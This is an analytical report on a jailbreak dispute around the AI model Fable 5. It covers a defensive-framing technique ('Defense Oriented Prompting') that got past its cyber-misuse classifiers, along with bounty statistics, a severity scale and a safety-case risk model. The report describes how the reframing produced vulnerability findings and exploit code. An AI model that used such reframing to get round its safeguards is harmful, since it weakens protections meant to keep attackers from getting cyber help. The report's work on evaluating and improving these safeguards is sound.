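The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

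### Was it a jailbreak?

The government saw a serious failure. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. According to CyberScoop, officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

The tests arguably had a gap. Anthropic gave its testers offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a system, and counted a success when the model completed one. Someone who asked for defensive work and stopped after getting a script for testing repairs would not have completed any of those tasks, so the tests could have included the Amazon technique thousands of times without recording a success.

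Anthropic had some warning. Both single-task jailbreaks from the public bounty were on simpler tasks with legitimate uses, and both required reframing the question or building extra tools around the model. Another testing company, ALICE, found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently. But Anthropic didn't publish a measurement of how often a defensive framing gets a borderline request past the classifiers.

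Anthropic says the technique only got into a deliberate "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that few dangerous ones get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. On this view, getting a blocked but harmless request answered is a minor bypass, and the margin worked because the dangerous requests stayed blocked.

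The results from weaker models support this explanation but don't fully establish it. Much of the code contained vulnerabilities that were already public, and other models could find everything that Fable 5 found. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same framing would unlock Fable 5's unusual abilities on harder code. To find out, someone would have to try the technique on vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find.

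The exploit code is also harder to place in the margin than the vulnerability finding. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers should block. The list treats finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk, but puts exploit development in a high-risk category that the company expects to block. A short demonstration for a simple vulnerability may not belong in the high-risk category. The list would have been more persuasive if Anthropic had published it before the dispute.

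Moussouris rejects the word "jailbreak". Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, quotes her calling the technique "Defense Oriented Prompting" and saying that defenders need it. Finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is everyday security work, and she argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. Alex Stamos, another security expert, told Axios that the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

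She is right that the work was useful to defenders. But Fable 5 refused one version of the request and accepted another, so the researchers got past a safeguard, whether or not that safeguard should have been there. Her prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour was only partly right. Anthropic blocked the specific technique, but the fix caused more false alarms for ordinary programmers.

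Much of this disagreement is about the success criteria in Chouldechova and colleagues' threat model. The Amazon researchers succeeded if success means getting an answer that the classifier should have blocked, but nobody has shown that they succeeded if it means getting dangerous help that other tools can't provide. The evidence best fits a real bypass that did little harm. The bypass also exposed a gap in the testing, which mainly affects claims about how reliably the classifiers enforce their own rules.

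### Which parts of the claim survived

The Amazon researchers didn't measure whether Fable 5 was easier to misuse than Opus 4.8, so their findings give no reason to doubt the large gap between Fable 5 and older models in Anthropic's automated test.

The reported technique also did not contradict the statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, because the technique was narrow. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in its July tests either, though Anthropic had added the new classifier by then. But the statement covers only what testers had found, and the UK institute was making progress towards a universal jailbreak when Fable 5 launched.

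Whether the safeguards withstood "several days" of expert attack depends on what counts as a failure. They failed within hours if answering one harmful question is enough, but they held for the institute's short testing period if the attacker has to complete a long operation reliably. A developer that reports how many days its safeguards withstood attack should also specify what it counted as a failure.

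The broad claim that Fable 5 was safe for general use is the hardest to assess. The Amazon report didn't refute it, because the researchers obtained nothing that other public models couldn't provide. But Anthropic's tests hadn't established it either, since the company published no comparison between its test attacks and real misuse attempts. If Anthropic had predicted before launch how often people would get low-risk requests past the classifiers, anyone could have checked whether the Amazon result fit that prediction. The government might still have acted, but the argument would have been about a specific prediction.

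### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
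- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker find or obtain the technique?

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is.

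Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it before anyone else could have would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would score CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the scale measures how much danger a jailbreak adds at a given time, and a low score doesn't mean that the safeguard worked.

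If Anthropic is right that other models can do everything in the Amazon report, the technique would be CJS-0. But the researchers found it within two days of release, and it resembles requests that defenders make constantly, which suggests that many users would come across it. If the test attacks left out such a technique, a forecast of how often people get past the classifiers would be badly wrong, even though the technique adds almost no danger.

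A tactic that anyone can find or copy is likely to become common in real attempts, while one that takes an expert months to find will probably stay rare unless somebody shares it. Ease of discovery doesn't fully determine how common a tactic is, because people also choose tactics by habit and by how well they work.

A developer could measure how easy a technique is to find instead of asking assessors to judge it. For example, the developer could give the product to 40 people who haven't seen the technique and count how many find it within a day. If 12 do, the technique is almost certainly easy enough to find that a realistic test should include it. The 40 people should resemble the attackers in the safety claim, since a trick that is obvious to a security professional may never occur to a fraudster, and vice versa.

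The score also needs updating. A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once someone posts it online. Its share of real attempts could rise just as suddenly, so a jump in discoverability is a good reason to update the attack suite.

### What no successes in 100,000 attempts can show

A long run of failures looks like very strong evidence. If every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of seeing none is

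p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

For 100,000 attempts, this gives an upper limit of 0.003 percent with 95 percent confidence. For the 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 itself, the limit is 0.15 percent, 50 times as high.

The count of zero refers to universal jailbreaks, and an attempt at one task could never show that a jailbreak was universal. Two single-task attempts in the public bounty succeeded, which gives a rate of 0.002 percent, with an upper limit of about 0.006 percent on the same assumptions.

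Those assumptions are the bigger problem. Attempts by one person aren't independent, because someone with a poor idea may try it 200 times. Anthropic doesn't give the number of participants, so suppose 500 people made 200 attempts each. The table treats each person's attempts as a group and applies the previous section's correction for near-copies.

| Assumption about one person's attempts (invented figures) | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper limit on success rate |
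|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| Correlation of 0.1 | About 4,800 | About 0.06% |
| All succeed or all fail | 500 | 0.6% |

The limit varies 200-fold across the rows, and the bounty results can't show which row is right. A developer can't estimate the correlation from a record of only failures, because the results don't vary.

Even a tighter limit wouldn't apply to attackers who differ from the participants. Suppose 1 percent of real attempts use a tactic that nobody in the bounty tried, and the tactic works 20 percent of the time. The real success rate is then at least 0.2 percent, about 67 times the limit of 0.003 percent, even though that limit was correct for the participants.

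Fable 5's testing suggests that such differences matter. The 100,000 attempts took roughly 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each. Participants couldn't reach the model through an API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and couldn't rewind the conversation after a block. A small team at Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting one strategy to the launch version of very similar safeguards and got it to work on the Firefox task, which the quick attempts mostly failed to do. Bounty rules also affect what people try and report (see the earlier section on bounties).

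A low success rate can also be less reassuring than it seems. At 0.003 percent, a million attempts would produce about 30 successes. If one of the successful attackers shared a universal jailbreak, other people's attempts would be more likely to succeed. For a claim about the most capable attackers, the time skilled testers took to succeed is more informative than the number of failed attempts.

### From red-team effort to estimated risk

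Clymer and colleagues' 2025 safety case shows how to use that time. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level. In theirs, a hypothetical developer wants to show that novices won't cause large-scale harm with help from its AI assistant. The argument relies on safeguards taking so long to get around that most people give up, so they don't have to stop every attacker.

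The argument starts with a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm. Each tester tries to get the assistant to fulfil as many as possible, and the developer records the number fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. It also estimates how quickly a novice would progress if the assistant had no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues connect the two with the equation

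p<sub>post</sub>(r/Q + E(r)) = p<sub>pre</sub>(r/Q).

Here r is the number of requests fulfilled, Q is the number a novice would make per unit of time without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. The functions p<sub>pre</sub> and p<sub>post</sub> give the chance of causing the harm after a given time, without and with safeguards. With safeguards, the attacker makes the same progress but takes E(r) longer. The developer then uses the risk formula given earlier to combine p<sub>post</sub> with an estimate of how long attackers are willing to keep going, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

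In the simplified example below, 50 novices a year try to cause the harm, and each needs the model to fulfill 100 requests. Without safeguards, this takes ten weeks. A novice who gets all 100 has a 5 percent chance of causing the harm, and one who stops earlier has no chance.

| Situation (invented figures) | Weeks evading safeguards | Total weeks | Novices willing to spend that long | Expected successes per year |
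|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 10 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Safeguards, with the testers' evasion time | 20 | 30 | 4% | 0.10 |
| Safeguards, if real attackers have an easier tactic | 2 | 12 | 34% | 0.85 |

The testers' results suggest that the safeguards prevent 90 percent of the harm. If real attackers know a tactic that the testers missed, the safeguards prevent only 15 percent. The two calculations differ only in the evasion time. A mismatch between testers and attackers therefore distorts the risk estimate, even if the developer worked out everything else carefully.

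Testers stand in for real attackers at several points in the argument. The share of test requests from each stage should match the share in a malicious person's requests. The model also assumes that novices would make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues use expert assessment to support the choice of requests in their example, and they also suggest studies of how much AI helps people with such tasks. Comparing test requests with real attempts would add valuable evidence, though there may be very few attempts at catastrophic harm to compare.

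Clymer and colleagues let testers look for jailbreaks on social media and buy them on black markets, so that they aren't weaker than real novices. Contractors who do the testing should own no shares in the developer, so that they have no reason to go easy on it. The developer doesn't train its safeguards on their attacks, apart from routinely patching the weaknesses they expose. Anthropic's automated test seems to fall short of this last standard, because it used a program from the same effort that supplied training data for the classifiers.

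Fable 5's published results wouldn't be enough to fill in the model. The automated attacker's 5 percent is the share of tasks it completed within 400 turns, which can't be converted into the weeks a person would need. The bounty results include total hours but no curve for each participant. The accounts of the UK institute's and Trajectory Labs' work come closest, since they mention hours and days.

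Shared jailbreaks can weaken the safeguards after release, so testing continues, and the developer promises to fix problems or restrict access before the estimated risk passes the threshold. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer has a month to respond. In one simulation, risk took three months to reach the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was enough. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within about three weeks of the export controls, but a cyberattack can take much less time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is difficult to use for harms that need only a few requests or can happen quickly.

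They describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but it is still useful because it shows which inputs matter. In the example above, a developer would learn far more by checking the 20-week estimate against real attackers' behaviour than by refining the 5 percent estimate.

### What official guidance asks for

The UK's AI Security Institute, some of whose staff worked on that safety case, sets out five steps in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers and its own assumptions. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Third parties should either collect some of the evidence or review it.

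None of the five steps involves comparing test attacks with real attempts. But a developer that names the attackers it is defending against has to some extent committed itself to making that comparison, because reviewers can then ask how it knows that its tests resemble what those attackers do. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that developers also need to link their measurements to levels of risk so that they can set thresholds for release.

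The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the code applies to providers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm. In it, companies that sign the code recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods and should keep assessing whether their safeguards work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they must also submit a report on the model before release and update it as risks change. The report covers the developer's risk analysis, its safeguards and any external evaluations.

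An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes two requirements relevant to representativeness. Developers should use their analysis of possible harms to design their tests, and should update that analysis with what they learn from monitoring after release. A developer that took the second requirement seriously could use the monitoring to run the kind of post-release check described earlier.

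The code also requires independent external evaluators, unless the developer can't find a qualified one or its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Comparable benchmark scores are part of the case for similarity. Relying on those scores is risky for misuse, because two models with similar scores may attract different attackers or fail against different tactics. Anthropic's public bounty made a related substitution, using Opus 4.8 in place of Fable 5, but the system card explains how the two sets of safeguards differed.

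Draft guidance from NIST, the US federal standards agency, says that misuse risk depends partly on attackers' motivations, resources and constraints. If so, a developer can't establish the risk just by testing the model.

### What a test report should disclose

A reader needs the following information to judge how far test results apply to real attackers:

- The exact safety claim, including the attackers, goals, product and period it covers, and what counts as a success.
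- The model and safeguards in each test, how they differ from the released product, and whether the developer trained the safeguards on similar attacks.
- The number of testers or programs, their skills, tools, incentives and time spent, and the largest share of attempts from any one of them.
- Every result by goal and tactic, including failures and partial successes, with the judge's error rates.
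- The source and dates of the reference set, the coverage, and the distance between the real and synthetic tactic mixes. If nobody made this comparison, the report should say so.
- The forecast for real attempts, if there is one, with its uncertainty and the date on which the developer will check it.
- The findings that would lead the developer to withdraw the claim.

Some of these details could help attackers, so the developer can publish tactics by category and give the rest to outside evaluators. Revealing how many people took part in a bounty is rarely dangerous.

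The bounty results show how much these details matter. Someone could overstate the results by writing, "Attackers failed to find a universal jailbreak in 100,000 attempts, so the chance of breaking Fable 5's safeguards is below 0.003 percent." Anthropic did not make this claim.

A claim that the evidence supports would instead read, "By June 5, 2026, participants in a public bounty had spent roughly 1,000 hours on about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak. They could not use the API or rewind after a block. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself had 2,000 submissions and no successes, but expert testers who had several days made partial progress. We conclude that a universal jailbreak is probably hard to find by hand in a short time. We have not compared these attempts with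 real misuse, so we do not estimate how often real attackers will succeed."
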